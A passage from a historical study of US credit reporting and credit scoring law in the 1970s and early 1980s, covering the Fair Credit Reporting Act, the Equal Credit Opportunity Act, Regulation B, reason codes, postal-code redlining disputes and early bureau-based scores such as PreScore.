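Much of the early legal commentary criticised the Act for protecting consumers too weakly. A Yale Law Journal note objected that bureaus did not have to tell people where their reports were. The Duke note questioned how useful this would be, since a report was increasingly likely to be in a computer's memory, and argued that it was more important for people to be able to find out what their files contained. It also identified a problem with the rules on interviews, which left each bureau to decide what was fact and what was opinion.

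A credit bureau could open a file on someone without their permission. The Act gave people a chance to correct their files but no way to opt out of having one.

### The 1973 report and its principles

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a general code for organisations that keep personal records. It had five principles:

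- No system of personal records should be secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how an organisation uses it.
- They should be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose, or passing it on for one, without their consent.
- They should be able to correct or amend their records.
- Organisations should make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

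The Fair Credit Reporting Act already partly met the principles on access, correction and reliability. It fell well short of the principle on consent, which would have been the most awkward for the bureaus because their business was collecting information about customers from one company and selling it to others.

Bushkin and Schaen (1975), in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, count the report among the more significant influences on the Privacy Act. But the act governed federal agencies. For private data banks, the bill described in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* provided only for a commission to study them and recommend changes. Lipartito finds that the investigations that followed recommended better security for company databases but no limits on their size, partly because hard data seemed less open to prejudice than a credit manager's opinion.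 Eight years after Gallagher's first hearings, government files were under tighter rules than private files, which had kept growing. According to Lipartito, the electronics company TRW bought Credit Data in 1969. TRW came to hold 50 million names on a mainframe in Anaheim, California.

### Whether the law prepared the ground for scoring

Lipartito argues that the credit laws of the 1970s helped credit scoring by favouring standardised, impersonal data. Kiviat makes a similar point about the 1970 Act, which put interview-based reports in a separate category with extra restrictions. This gave legal force to a distinction that the computerised bureaus were already drawing between objective and subjective information.

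The Act's rules make some kinds of information easier to keep than others. If a customer disputes a coded entry for a payment 60 days late, the bureau can check it against the store's ledger. To check a neighbour's remark about heavy drinking, the bureau has to go back to the neighbour, and it must delete the remark if it cannot verify it. The Act also exempted any report that contained only a company's own dealings with a customer, so a store could tell another store how someone had paid without becoming subject to the rules for bureaus. Lenders valued this exemption. When Alaska considered a credit reporting bill, the law firm Faulkner, Banfield, Doogan & Holmes (1976) asked for a similar one on behalf of Household Finance Corporation, which would otherwise have had to write to a customer every time it gave another lender a credit rating.

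The bureaus would have had good reason to standardise their records even if Gallagher had never held a hearing. Credit Data computerised its Los Angeles files five years before the Act, and national retailers such as Sears had begun computerising their accounts in the 1950s. By 1966 two nationwide bank card networks were operating, and they needed quick answers about strangers. The restrictions on interviews may also have mattered less to lenders than Kiviat's account implies, because investigators collected most of this material for insurance companies, as the Duke note points out.

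Lipartito's best evidence is a comparison with business credit. Dun & Bradstreet, the main agency reporting on companies, still relied heavily on written reports and interviews long after consumer lenders had turned to scores. But the two markets differed in more than the law. Retailers had been sharing their customers' payment records through local bureaus for decades, whereas wholesalers kept theirs from competitors, and banks were reluctant to tell Dun & Bradstreet about their business customers. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the law's effect. In the abstract of *The narrative and the algorithm*, Lipartito makes the more modest claim that the laws "reinforced" a move to scoring, which the evidence supports.

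The scorecards lenders used in 1970 relied mainly on application forms, which the Act did not cover. The Act required bureaus to take care that their facts were accurate, but it set no rules on which facts were fair reasons to refuse someone credit. A lender could still take points off for an applicant's sex or marital status without violating the Act.

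## Equal credit law and the dispute over judging people by statistics (1972–1977)

In October 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The women's and civil rights groups behind the Act complained that lenders were refusing people who could pay, unlike earlier critics of the credit bureaus, who had objected to how much companies knew about people. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) recounts testimony to Congress about lenders who required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. Racial discrimination in home loans had been illegal since 1968, but no such ban covered other consumer credit. Kiviat, drawing on the historian Louis Hyman, reports that into the early 1970s lenders routinely used race to allocate points and to pick out applications for extra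 scrutiny.

These campaigners wanted more people to be able to borrow. Their allies in Congress accepted that credit was a privilege, not a right, and that lenders could go on refusing bad risks. The argument was about how lenders could fairly identify bad risks.

### Two ideas of a fair decision

The National Commission on Consumer Finance's *Consumer Credit in the United States* (1972) made the case for judging borrowers by statistics. Congress had set up the commission in 1968 to study the lending business. Its staff, who drafted the findings, reasoned that a lender can never be certain about an individual and so must rely on what it knows about groups. They expected competition to reduce prejudice, because a lender that turns away good customers out of prejudice loses them to a competitor. They also expected scoring to help, because it shows which traits are related to repayment. Poon,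 who has followed the argument through the hearings, quotes the report's view that statistical discrimination was as acceptable in lending as in insurance.

Five of the six members of Congress on the commission attached statements dissenting from parts of the report. One of them, Henry Gonzalez of Texas, objected that many of the findings were really the staff's. The commission had also paid for a Purdue University study in which Ronda Paul tried and failed to build a scorecard for low-income borrowers. She concluded that many of the questions on the usual application form were irrelevant to poorer people, and suggested that questions about churches, clubs and magazines might work better.

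By contrast, Leonor Sullivan, a Missouri congresswoman who sat on the commission, said the 1974 Act required lenders to look at the individual's creditworthiness and not at "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". The US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, told Congress that lenders should assess every application individually and not use statistical findings. Its chairman, Arthur Flemming, wanted lenders to treat older people as individuals even if a study showed that they were a slightly greater risk as a group.

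Congress returned to the subject in 1975, when it considered extending the Act to race, religion, national origin and age. The House Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs' *To amend the Equal credit opportunity act of 1974* (1975) records two days of hearings in April, and the Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs' *Equal credit opportunity act amendments and Consumer leasing act-1975* (1975) records three more in July. Fair Isaac's customers testified, though the company itself did not. Poon finds that their accounts of scoring were remarkably uniform because they had all learned about it from the company.

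Montgomery Ward, which had used the company's scorecards since the early 1960s, gave the fullest defence of scoring. Its assistant corporate credit manager contrasted it with "blackballing", the older practice of refusing everyone in a suspect group. Ward's scorecards used about 12 facts, and he said no single fact could get an applicant accepted or refused. Together, Ward's 26 scorecards allowed about half a trillion combinations of answers. He argued that the system therefore treated each applicant as a member of many groups at once and avoided discriminating against any class of people.

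That number is less impressive than it sounds. Ward's most elaborate system allowed for 124 billion combinations of traits, hundreds of times the population of the United States, so most combinations cannot have matched even one of Ward's past customers. The points for each trait still came from how a group of customers had behaved.

It is also unclear what judging someone individually would have meant. John Martin, who spoke for two associations of retired people, said that lenders should judge a man in his seventies with no credit history as they would a man in his twenties, by his income, assets, employment record and residence. But a steady job reassures a lender only because people with steady jobs usually repay, so Martin was relying on group traits too. In practice, the two sides disagreed about which traits a lender could consider, and whether proof that a trait predicted repayment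 was enough to justify using it.

### Age and the word "solely"

Age was the most disputed trait. Martin explained that many department stores no longer accepted a cheque from anyone without a major credit card, so people who had paid cash all their lives were applying for credit after 65. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, wrote to customers who had reached 63 asking them to stop drawing on their credit accounts. A Mr Brown of New Jersey was turned down for a MasterCharge card after being invited to apply. He had a retirement income of over $14,000, owned his apartment outright, and owed only $50, to Texaco.

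Banks partly blamed their insurers. Card issuers gave customers free life insurance to cover the debt, and the insurers would not cover people over 65. The House banking committee answered that only a small percentage of loans required such insurance. Its report on the bill, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), also included figures from Montgomery Ward. Customers aged 18 to 24 were six to eight months behind on 0.93% of the money they owed, compared with 0.15% for those 65 and over.

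The figures were subject to selection bias because Ward had already screened these customers, but they were still a good argument against a blanket age limit. They were also awkward for supporters of individual judgment, whose best evidence was that older people, as a group, paid their bills.

Lenders were more willing to give up blanket age limits than to remove age from their scorecards. National BankAmericard, later Visa, supported a ban on discrimination by race or religion but asked Congress to treat age differently. The American Bankers Association proposed banning lenders from refusing credit "solely" because of an arbitrary age limit. The Interbank Card Association, which ran MasterCharge, wanted the word "solely" in the ban on racial and religious discrimination as well.

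The word would have allowed a bank's scorecard to take off 20 points at age 65, even if those points were the reason a particular applicant fell short, because age was never the only thing the scorecard counted. A bank would still have broken the law by refusing everyone over 65.

### The Household Finance scorecards

Sheldon Feldman of the Federal Trade Commission told Congress that a large finance company's points system had given seven points to white applicants, four to applicants of Spanish origin and none to black applicants. Senator Proxmire called this "shocking". The company was Household Finance, which the Justice Department had investigated in 1970 and 1971.

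Feldman pointed out that two otherwise identical applicants could get different decisions because of their race. If the cut-off was 100 and three applicants each had 95 points from the other questions, the white applicant would finish with 102 and get the loan, while the applicant of Spanish origin, with 99, and the black applicant, with 95, would not. Montgomery Ward was right that no single trait decides every case on a scorecard, but one can change the outcome for applicants near the cut-off.

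Household agreed in a settlement to stop considering race, but maintained that the government had no authority over its lending outside real estate. Feldman used this to argue for a broader law. The company also wrote to the Senate that the points came from an experimental guide developed by an outside firm. It said it had voluntarily dropped the guide in 1970. Poon identifies the firm as Fair Isaac.

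Robert Sanderson, a Fair Isaac analyst on the project, told Poon why the company tested the effect of race. Household's application forms had a box in which staff circled N for "Negro" or S for "Spanish". When a Household executive said he felt that a black man would not pay as well as a white man in the same circumstances, Earl Isaac proposed checking the data. Fair Isaac built two scorecards from the records of a large group of Household's customers, one with race and one without. The two gave the same results, and Fair Isaac gave Household scorecards that left race out.

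In the same interview, Sanderson said that race did predict repayment if you knew nothing else about the applicant. Both statements can be true. If white customers were more likely to own their homes, for example, a scorecard that gave points for home ownership would already favour them, and adding race would change very little. But that also means a scorecard without race would have refused much the same people as one with it.

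Selection bias also limits the finding, because Household had chosen these customers while its managers believed that race mattered. Suppose its staff had accepted 600 of 1,000 white applicants but only the strongest 100 of 1,000 black applicants, and 95% of each group had repaid. Race would then not predict repayment among these 700 customers. Measuring the harm done by the managers' belief would require knowing how many of the 900 refused black applicants would have repaid, and the records would not show that. Poon makes the same objection.

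Fair Isaac had been willing to include race as a factor. It considered a trait fair to use if it improved the prediction, whatever the trait meant socially, a standard Congress was about to reject.

### What the 1976 amendments and Regulation B required

President Ford signed the amendments in March 1976. They banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and protected people who received public assistance or had exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Ford had backed the bill the previous November as part of a response to the Arab boycott of Israel, which had led to allegations of religious discrimination in American banking, and his support had little to do with scoring.

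The amendments closed the gap in the Fair Credit Reporting Act that scorecards had exposed. Anyone refused credit could now get the specific reasons from the lender, whether or not the lender had bought a credit report. Lenders that used scorecards therefore had to give specific reasons for refusals based on a total score, which soon caused another dispute.

The House had wanted to let lenders consider age only in an applicant's favour, apart from checking that the person was old enough to sign a contract. The Senate had wanted to let scientifically sound scoring systems count both age and public assistance. The final law let an "empirically derived" system consider age if it was statistically sound, but prohibited it from giving an elderly applicant's age a negative value. The law did not allow points for public assistance, and it did not include the word "solely".

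A scorecard could therefore give a 45-year-old more points than a 25-year-old if the lender's records supported this, but it could not take points off a 70-year-old for being old. A loan officer who decided by judgment had less freedom, but could still ask about age to work out, for example, how long an applicant's income would last, or count age in an older applicant's favour.

The Federal Reserve had to turn the law into detailed rules, known as Regulation B. It began with the Federal Reserve Board's *Preliminary hearing scheduled to receive public comment and suggestion* (1976), a notice issued on 1 April, and the new bans took effect in March 1977. An acceptable scorecard was formally called an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit system. By Marron's summary, such a system had to be based on an analysis of applicants' traits and defaults in representative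 samples. The members of Congress who settled the final bill also expected the system to reflect the lender's experience with its own customers.

Regulation B called everything else a "judgmental system". This included a loan officer's decisions and any points table that a manager had made up from experience. To avoid this label, a lender using a points table had to be able to show where the numbers came from.

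### The effects test

A scorecard that leaves out race can still contain proxies for it, which are permitted facts that carry much of the same information. The House committee therefore endorsed the effects test, also called disparate impact, which the Supreme Court had established for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Under this test, a practice can be illegal because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

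The Act does not mention the test. David Hsia, a Federal Reserve staff lawyer, wrote in 1977 that Congress had expressed its intention "almost as an aside". Cubita and Hartmann (2006), in *The ECOA Discrimination Proscription and Disparate Impact*, question the assumption that the Act's wording covers neutral practices. Regulation B is still in dispute, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025) opposed plans to change it.

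Hsia described the test in three steps. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives points for owning a home, and the lender accepts 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 black applicants.

1. The person suing has to show that a particular practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Here black applicants are accepted at 70% of the white rate. Employment cases often use 80% as a rough threshold, so the gap would probably be large enough, provided the home-ownership points caused it.
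2. The lender can answer that the practice is related to creditworthiness. It might show that 2% of its home owners defaulted, compared with 6% of its renters.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would serve the lender as well and do less harm. Suppose that replacing the home-ownership question with one about past payments would raise the number of black applicants accepted to 540, or 90% of the white figure, without any more defaults. The lender would then lose. If defaults rose noticeably, it would have a good defence.

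A real case would be harder to prove than this because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, not of everyone who applied.

The test favors whoever has the data. A lender with a properly built scorecard already has the comparison it needs for the second step, while a lender that relies on its loan officers' experience would have to produce one. Hsia thought that lenders could measure repayment much more precisely than employers could measure job performance. The figures applicants need for the first step often do not exist, because Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending.

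According to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had successfully used the test against credit scores as of 2022. They suggest this is partly because regulators take a generous view of what counts as a business need. Lenders have also argued that scoring gives more credit to minority applicants than other methods do, an argument Kumar and colleagues find credible.

### How the law helped to sell scorecards

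Fair Isaac's customers had asked Congress not to restrict the information they could use. Congress restricted it anyway, but the new law gave other lenders a reason to buy scorecards. If a woman accused a lender of refusing her because of her sex, the lender could produce the scorecard, show that it gave no points for sex, and add up her total. Without a scorecard, the lender would have to persuade a court that its loan officer had been honest.

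In 1976 *Banking*, a magazine of the American Bankers Association, published an article of advice on the new rules. Its editors told banks that made many consumer loans but did not use scoring, "you had better start doing so – fast, and well". The article's author, the lawyer Roland Brandel, warned that subjective credit decisions invited expensive lawsuits. Sanderson later said the Act had been "a real benefit to Fair Isaac" because it pushed reluctant lenders into scoring.

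The law also strengthened the financial case for buying a scorecard, at least for large lenders. A lender that broke the law could owe an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages, on top of any actual losses and legal costs. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages was $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever was less. A lender worth $50 million or more could lose over 15 times the $32,000 price of a scorecard in one class action. For a lender worth $1 million, the limit was $10,000, less than a third of that price. The International Consumer Credit Association, a trade group, warned that the cost and legal risk of the new rules would drive small lenders out of business.

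Lenders that used scorecards still faced legal risk. Brandel warned that badly designed systems would also attract lawsuits, and that even sound ones had legal problems. A member of the Federal Reserve Board had told Congress in 1975 that giving extra points to married people was probably illegal under the original Act. Hsia concluded that how the Act applied to scoring was still almost entirely unsettled. According to Poon, the first definite reassurance came only in 1997, when the regulator of national banks said that applicants with different scores were not in the same position, so a lender that relied on scores alone could treat them differently.

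### Why the law favoured scoring

Marron argues that the state officially approved scoring, and that Regulation B recognised scorecards as objective and presented them as a way to replace prejudice with a judgment of merit. Poon considers this too simple. Congress applied the same bans to scorecards as to loan officers, which it would probably not have done if it had thought scoring inherently fair. Even the 1972 commission, which admired scoring, opposed making it compulsory because small lenders could not afford it.

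In 1989 the economists Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Durkin attributed the change to competition. They described the Act as little more than a "monument to principles", because lenders already had a financial reason to replace prejudice with statistics. Poon answers that competition alone could not have spread scoring, because many lenders could not afford it. The age limits are also evidence against the economists' view. Ward's figures suggested that older customers were among the safest, yet several large banks still turned them away in the 1970s.

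Poon's explanation is that scoring happened to suit how officials enforced the law. Regulators wanted lenders to apply the same rules to everyone and keep records that an examiner could check, and scorecards met both demands. The Civil Rights Commission had unintentionally strengthened the case for scoring. It told lenders not to use statistics, but also told them to apply objective criteria consistently, which is much easier with a scorecard than with hundreds of loan officers.

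This explanation fits the advice in *Banking* better than the other two, but Poon goes too far in saying that legislators favoured no method of deciding. They let scorecards give points for age, which loan officers could not do in the same way, so Marron is right that the law gave scoring a special status. The law was also not the only cause, since an internal history of Fair Isaac dates the improvement in lenders' attitudes to about 1972, two years before the first Act. Without a count of scorecards sold before and after 1976, nobody can say how much of the later growth the law caused.

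Marron also draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that weak institutions rely on numbers when outsiders challenge their authority. A rule that anyone can check is easier to defend than an expert's judgment. The banks that *Banking* was advising in 1976 fit this description well, since they faced lawsuits over decisions they had never had to explain before.

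Porter's argument explains the 1960s less well. Montgomery Ward and Household adopted scoring to gain better control over their own branches, at a time when few outsiders were asking how they chose their customers. The argument could perhaps extend to executives who distrusted their clerks, but that distrust was not outside pressure. In the 1970s, outsiders had only limited trust in the numbers. Congress prohibited lenders from using race and sex, however well these predicted repayment, and accepted scorecards only on that condition.

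## The campaign against credit scoring at its height (1978–1982)

From March 1977, lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal, which was awkward for those that used scorecards. If an applicant scored 107 and the cut-off was 128, the true reason for the refusal was that the score was too low, but the applicant would have learned nothing from that. Under the current rule, as quoted on the compliance website BankersOnline, failure to reach "a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason.

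The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia explained in a 1979 order in Cherry's case that lenders could either send reasons to everyone they refused or send a notice giving people 60 days to ask for them. The Federal Reserve supplied a sample form with 19 reasons to tick and a blank space for others. A loan officer who refused someone because of low income could tick "insufficient income," but on a scorecard every answer contributes to the total, so the lender needed a way to identify the answers most responsible for a low score.

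### Working back from a total to its reasons

Lenders used reason codes, short standard statements of why a score was not higher. To choose them, the lender subtracted the applicant's points on each item from a reference value and reported the largest shortfalls.

The reference value might be the average for applicants who just passed, or the most points anyone can earn. The table shows both for an invented applicant who scored 107 when the cut-off was 128.

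| Item | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall from average | Most points possible | Shortfall from most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal code area | 12 | 36 | 24 | 40 | 28 |
| Bank accounts | 16 | 24 | 8 | 34 | 18 |
| Income | 37 | 40 | 3 | 70 | 33 |
| Years in job | 42 | 30 | −12 | 52 | 10 |
| Total | 107 | 130 | 23 | 196 | 89 |

Compared with people who just passed, this applicant's main weakness is her address, so the lender would report her area first, then her bank accounts, then her income. If she had received the average 36 points for her area, she would have scored 131 and passed. Average points for both bank accounts and income would have raised her score only to 118.

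If the lender instead compares her points with the maximum possible, income comes first and the area second, although her answers, her score and the decision do not change. Regulation B does not prescribe one method, so two lenders with identical scorecards could honestly give the same person different main reasons.

Overlapping items cause another problem, which *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (Turner and McBurnett, 2019) describes in modern scores. Anyone who has been 60 days late with a payment must first have been 30 days late, so a score that counts both splits the effect of paying late between two items. Suppose an applicant's shortfalls are 14 points for 30-day delays, 12 for 60-day delays and 15 for having only recently opened a first account. The lender would list the new account first, although paying late accounts for 26 points. The arithmetic supports this criticism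 of the usual method, though Turner and McBurnett had a commercial reason to make it, since they work for Equifax and were seeking a patent on a method that groups related items.

Even a well-chosen reason code doesn't show how many points the applicant lost on that item, how close the total was to the cut-off, or why the item should have anything to do with paying a debt.

### How reason codes led to a bill

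Amoco gave Cherry three reasons for refusing her credit: her level of income, her type of bank references, and "our previous credit experience in your immediate geographical area". Without the third reason, she might never have known that her address had counted against her. She sued in April 1978, arguing that because housing in Atlanta was segregated, marking applicants down for where they lived amounted to racial discrimination. She also complained that the other two reasons were false, misleading or too vague.

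Congress soon took up the same grievance. Poon traces a Senate bill, S. 15, to an "offensive" reason code that Fair Isaac had designed so that lenders could comply with the duty to explain. The bill targeted credit card redlining, the practice of refusing people cards because of where they lived. The duty to explain was meant to protect individual applicants, but it had also revealed a policy that they could oppose together.

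A subcommittee held hearings on the bill on 4 and 5 June 1979. Poon dates them to 1978, but the catalogue record of the Senate Banking Committee's *Credit card redlining* (1979) gives the later date, and the 96th Congress, which held them, first met in January 1979.

Six days before the hearings opened, the government had sued Montgomery Ward and settled the case. The Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980) describes the complaint, which alleged that Ward had given refused applicants inaccurate and misleading reasons, citing some factors it had not considered and omitting others it had scored. Ward agreed to pay $175,000, to send proper reasons to applicants who had not received them, and to stop using postal codes or similar geographic factors.

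The penalty was small for a company with net sales of $3.62 billion in 1974, but the case damaged one of the industry's better arguments. Ward had told Congress that a scorecard was fair because anyone could check a decision against the record, but applicants could not do so if the lender misreported what it had scored. The settlement also achieved at one large retailer much of what S. 15 was meant to achieve by law.

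### Bill Fair's testimony

William Blackwell spoke for Amoco at the hearings and named Fair Isaac, which lenders had avoided doing in their earlier testimony on equal credit. Bill Fair also appeared, and estimated that scoring aided 20 to 30% of the tens of millions of credit decisions made each year.

Fair said little about postal codes and argued more generally against banning information. If a scorecard loses a useful fact, it separates good risks from bad ones less well, and the lender ends up with more bad accounts for the same number of borrowers. He warned that the bill's results might be "directly contrary to the intention".

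Senator Carl Levin of Michigan asked whether this argument applied to race. Fair said he obeyed the law, but when Levin pressed him, he agreed that lenders should be free to consider race if it helped predict repayment. He gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He did not consider a trait a stereotype if it improved the prediction and the scorecard weighed it alongside other tested facts.

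Fair did not object to helping groups that tended to score too low for credit. He wanted Congress to "separate the social choices from the mechanism" that carried them out. If Congress wanted to favour women, he argued, it should set a figure, such as an acceptance rate one percentage point higher, and lenders would comply. Suppose a cut-off of 180 would admit 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. To meet a target of 460 women, the lender could lower the women's cut-off just enough to accept the ten who had come closest to 180. Everyone could then see how much help the law was giving and, in time, how much it cost in unpaid debts.

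This was a serious proposal, and more candid than banning certain questions and hoping for the right result. But it conflicted with the Act, because a lender with separate cut-offs for men and women would be treating applicants differently because of their sex. Outside home loans, lenders generally could not record race, so nobody could have measured whether they had met a target. Congress would have had to adopt open preferences for particular groups, which Poon considers politically tenuous.

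Fair's warning about accuracy also depends on how much the banned fact adds to the others. In Fair Isaac's own test for Household Finance, the gain from adding race was, in Sanderson's words, "infinitesimal and not anything worth fighting for". A postal code might have added more, since Amoco had rated areas using its past losses. But Amoco never had to show the court how much less accurate its system would have been with only the other 37 factors.

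S. 15 did not become law, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still has no general ban on considering an applicant's address. There was little sign of mass public pressure for the bill. In 1979 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division received complaints or other information about possible violations of the Act by only 135 lenders, up from 124 the year before. The low number worried the department, because other agencies were reporting enough violations to suggest that many lenders were breaking the law unnoticed. The department also reported that virtually nobody had brought a class action. Applicants may not have complained because they didn't know what lenders had done, but their silence still made it easier for Congress not to act.

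### What the Federal Reserve did

The Federal Reserve had begun its own inquiry before the hearings. On 19 April it asked the public how the rules against discrimination should apply to certain scoring systems, in *Regulation B amended to clarify definition of creditor* (1979). In June it allowed more time for answers, in *Extension of public comment period* (1979). The Justice Department sent extensive comments in August and expected the outcome to substantially affect how easily people could get credit.

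The Federal Reserve's *Board seeks public comment on two interpretations of Regulation B* (1980) announced two draft interpretations sixteen months after the Board's first notice. One covered how lenders considered income, and the other covered how they disclosed reasons for refusals. Neither covered addresses, the subject of S. 15.

Under the approach regulators eventually adopted, a lender has to report the factors it scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a debt. This dealt with the kind of misreporting that Ward had settled over, but it did not require the lender to show that the connection made sense. A lender could still take off points for an old car if it told the applicant that the car's age had counted.

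The rule protected applicants against false explanations. It also made scoring easier to run, because once lenders knew what an acceptable explanation looked like, they could have a computer print one for every refusal. Officials had improved the notice but had not decided which facts lenders could fairly use.

### Why Cherry could not prove discrimination

That left the effects test as the main way to challenge a postal code rating. Cherry won two important rulings. In November 1979 the court held that a white applicant could sue if discrimination against black people had also harmed her. In June 1980 it held that the effects test applied to credit, because otherwise the Act would help only in the rare case where a lender admitted refusing someone for a forbidden reason.

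She lost on the evidence. Her expert, a sociologist, plotted the share of applicants that Amoco accepted in each low-rated postal area against the share of residents who were white, and found that the two rose together. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia pointed out that the acceptance rates reflected all 38 factors, so people in mostly black areas might have been losing points for income, occupation or something else. The chart's racial figures also covered all residents of an area, and Amoco's applicants might have been quite different from their neighbours.

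The court looked for another basis for the same conclusion but found none. Most of the low-rated areas were predominantly white, and 60% of the people living in the low-rated areas were white. These areas included Buckhead, a well-known white district with moderate to high incomes.

The judge recognised that these figures do not rule out a strong racial effect. If segregation pushed black families of every income into the same few areas, a black applicant could be much more likely to have a low-rated address than a white applicant with the same good salary. The judge suggested comparing only people who earned enough to be likely customers. If 700 of 1,000 such black residents had lived in low-rated areas, but only 300 of 1,000 such white residents, Cherry would have had the beginnings of a case. Amoco would then have had to show that the ratings improved its predictions.

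Nobody had given the court those figures. Amoco's computer presumably held its applicants' incomes, but Regulation B barred the company from storing their race. Amoco won because Cherry failed to prove harm, and it never had to prove that its ratings were fair.

### Objective but arbitrary

In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, the marketing scholar Noel Capon (1978) accepted that points systems might be objective but argued that they also let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. He illustrated this with the points that retailers gave for two consumer characteristics. In 1982 he criticized scoring again, objecting to the lack of any explanation for the correlations, the choice of traits, the quality of the samples, and managers' power to override the result.

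Fair Isaac's sample scorecard of 1977 gave applicants more points for less than a year in a job than for two years, which shows why someone might call objective points arbitrary. People who had just changed jobs may really have been safer borrowers. Or the lender's managers may have accepted only the most impressive of them, or the difference may have been an accident of the sample. The scorecard gave the same points whichever explanation was true, but the two-year employee would deserve fewer points only if the first one was.

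Lenders had already found patterns they could not explain. A senior vice-president of Republic Bank of Dallas told Congress in 1975 that he had been amazed to find that the bank's credit-card scorecard could not tell good borrowers from bad ones on its check-credit accounts, which let customers borrow by writing special cheques. He concluded that each type of loan needed its own scorecard. The industry generally answered the complaint about missing explanations in the same way. Ward's manager said that a trait "earns" its points by separating good accounts from bad ones, and that new data would correct the points when conditions changed.

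This is a good reply if the lender only wants to know whether a pattern will hold among similar customers next year. An insurer can use the fact that young drivers have more accidents without fully knowing why. The reply is weaker for an applicant, because if nobody knows why a trait predicts repayment, nobody can tell whether it means the same thing in her case or whether the pattern will hold in a recession. The industry never supplied the explanation, and lenders found they could do business without it.

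Weak samples are a more ordinary statistical problem, which can arise when a lender rates postal codes. Suppose every customer has a 5% chance of defaulting, wherever they live. An area with only ten customers then has about a 9% chance of two or more defaults. Among 100 such areas, about nine would show default rates of at least 20%, four times the true rate, by luck. A lender that rated areas on these records would mark down those nine even though they were no riskier than the rest.

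The industry could answer part of this criticism by using data on more customers, which shrinks the accidental differences, and by testing scorecards on accounts kept out of the original calculation. Regulation B's definition of a sound system pushed lenders in that direction. But more data of the same kind could not correct for the applicants whom lenders had always refused, so the objection about selection bias remained.

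### The objection from human dignity

Some critics thought it degrading to have a computer sort people by their traits, and better samples would not have satisfied them. Weinberg recovers this objection, which later accounts of scoring had largely omitted. Scoring seemed to confirm a wider fear that the computer age had no room for "fully fleshed human beings". Opponents said scoring took away applicants' agency and reinforced the social hierarchy.

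The complaint about agency is about what a person can do to affect the decision. An applicant who lost points for having no telephone, renting a room or living in the wrong postal area had not wronged any lender. She could pay every bill on time and still get the same score. A lender that looked at her past payments would at least have been judging something she had done, although illness or job loss can also ruin a payment record.

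Lenders later dropped most of these personal traits, for what Weinberg describes as economic reasons. This removed much of the complaint about agency, but the industry had not answered it, since Fair was still defending the use of any trait that predicted repayment when he spoke to the Senate.

Fair Isaac's supporters had a strong reply to the idea that scoring was less dignified than what it replaced. A retired executive told Poon about a lunch in the mid-1970s with the president of a southern finance company, who complained, using a racial slur, that women and black people had the vote. Applicants to that company might well have preferred a scorecard. The executive had sold scorecards and was recalling the lunch some thirty years later, and his story cannot show how common such views were among lenders. Still, a person who decides alone and keeps no record of why can humiliate an applicant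 at least as badly as a computer can.

The comparison doesn't answer the whole objection, because two methods can both be degrading. Sanderson told Poon that odds of 10 to 1 are 10 to 1 whatever a person's race. He also acknowledged that lenders using scoring would refuse more people from less privileged groups, because they tended to score lower. Equal treatment in his sense means that the lender makes the same decision for everyone with the same estimated risk. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity wants a chance to show that the estimate is wrong about her, and even an accurate scorecard doesn't give her one.

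A manager who can override a refusal might take into account that an applicant has been at her address only a short time because her old building burned down. But Capon's criticism of overrides shows why lenders could not simply allow more of them. If managers reverse 50 of 1,000 refusals, and mostly for people who remind them of themselves, they bring back the favouritism that scorecards were supposed to remove. A lender can limit this by making managers record their reasons and by checking later how the 50 accounts turned out, but that takes time and staff, which lenders had bought scorecards to save.

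## Scores built from repayment records, and their spread to cards and mortgages (1980s–1990s)

In the late 1970s, Fair Isaac began to build scorecards that used only people's credit bureau reports instead of their application forms. A client at a Kansas City bank had suggested the idea to O.D. Nelson, Fair Isaac's head of sales. Poon describes the resulting product, PreScore, which banks used to decide whom to send credit card offers.

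Banks were already screening their mailing lists with bureau data, but they dropped anyone who failed a single requirement. A bank that excluded everyone who had ever paid a bill 60 days late, for example, would make no offer to someone with one such bill and ten years of prompt payment on six accounts. PreScore subtracted points for the late bill and added points for the rest, so a good record could outweigh one lapse. According to a Fair Isaac internal history, two PreScore mailings took the Kansas City bank from third to first among the city's card issuers. The history has no information on how well the new customers repaid.

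Before PreScore, Fair Isaac had used only five facts from bureau reports: the age of the file, the number of satisfactory ratings, the number of inquiries (requests by lenders to see the file), and the numbers of minor and major negative entries. For PreScore, the women who coded the company's data at home went through the reports line by line, recording when each loan or card was opened, its limit and balance, and any late payments. This gave the analysts hundreds of new measures to test, such as the largest share of the limit a person had used on any one card.

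| | Application score | Bureau score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical facts | Job, address, home ownership, telephone | Payment history, debts, age of accounts, inquiries |
| Who supplies them | The applicant | Lenders and public records, through a bureau |
| When a lender can use it | After someone applies | At any time, even if nobody has applied |

### Three bureaus and one scale

A score that any lender could buy required bureaus covering most of the country. In the 1970s and 1980s a few computerised bureaus bought out hundreds of local ones, as Lauer recounts in Financial History (2017). Five large regional bureaus remained at the end of the 1970s, and a decade later there were three, each nearly national.

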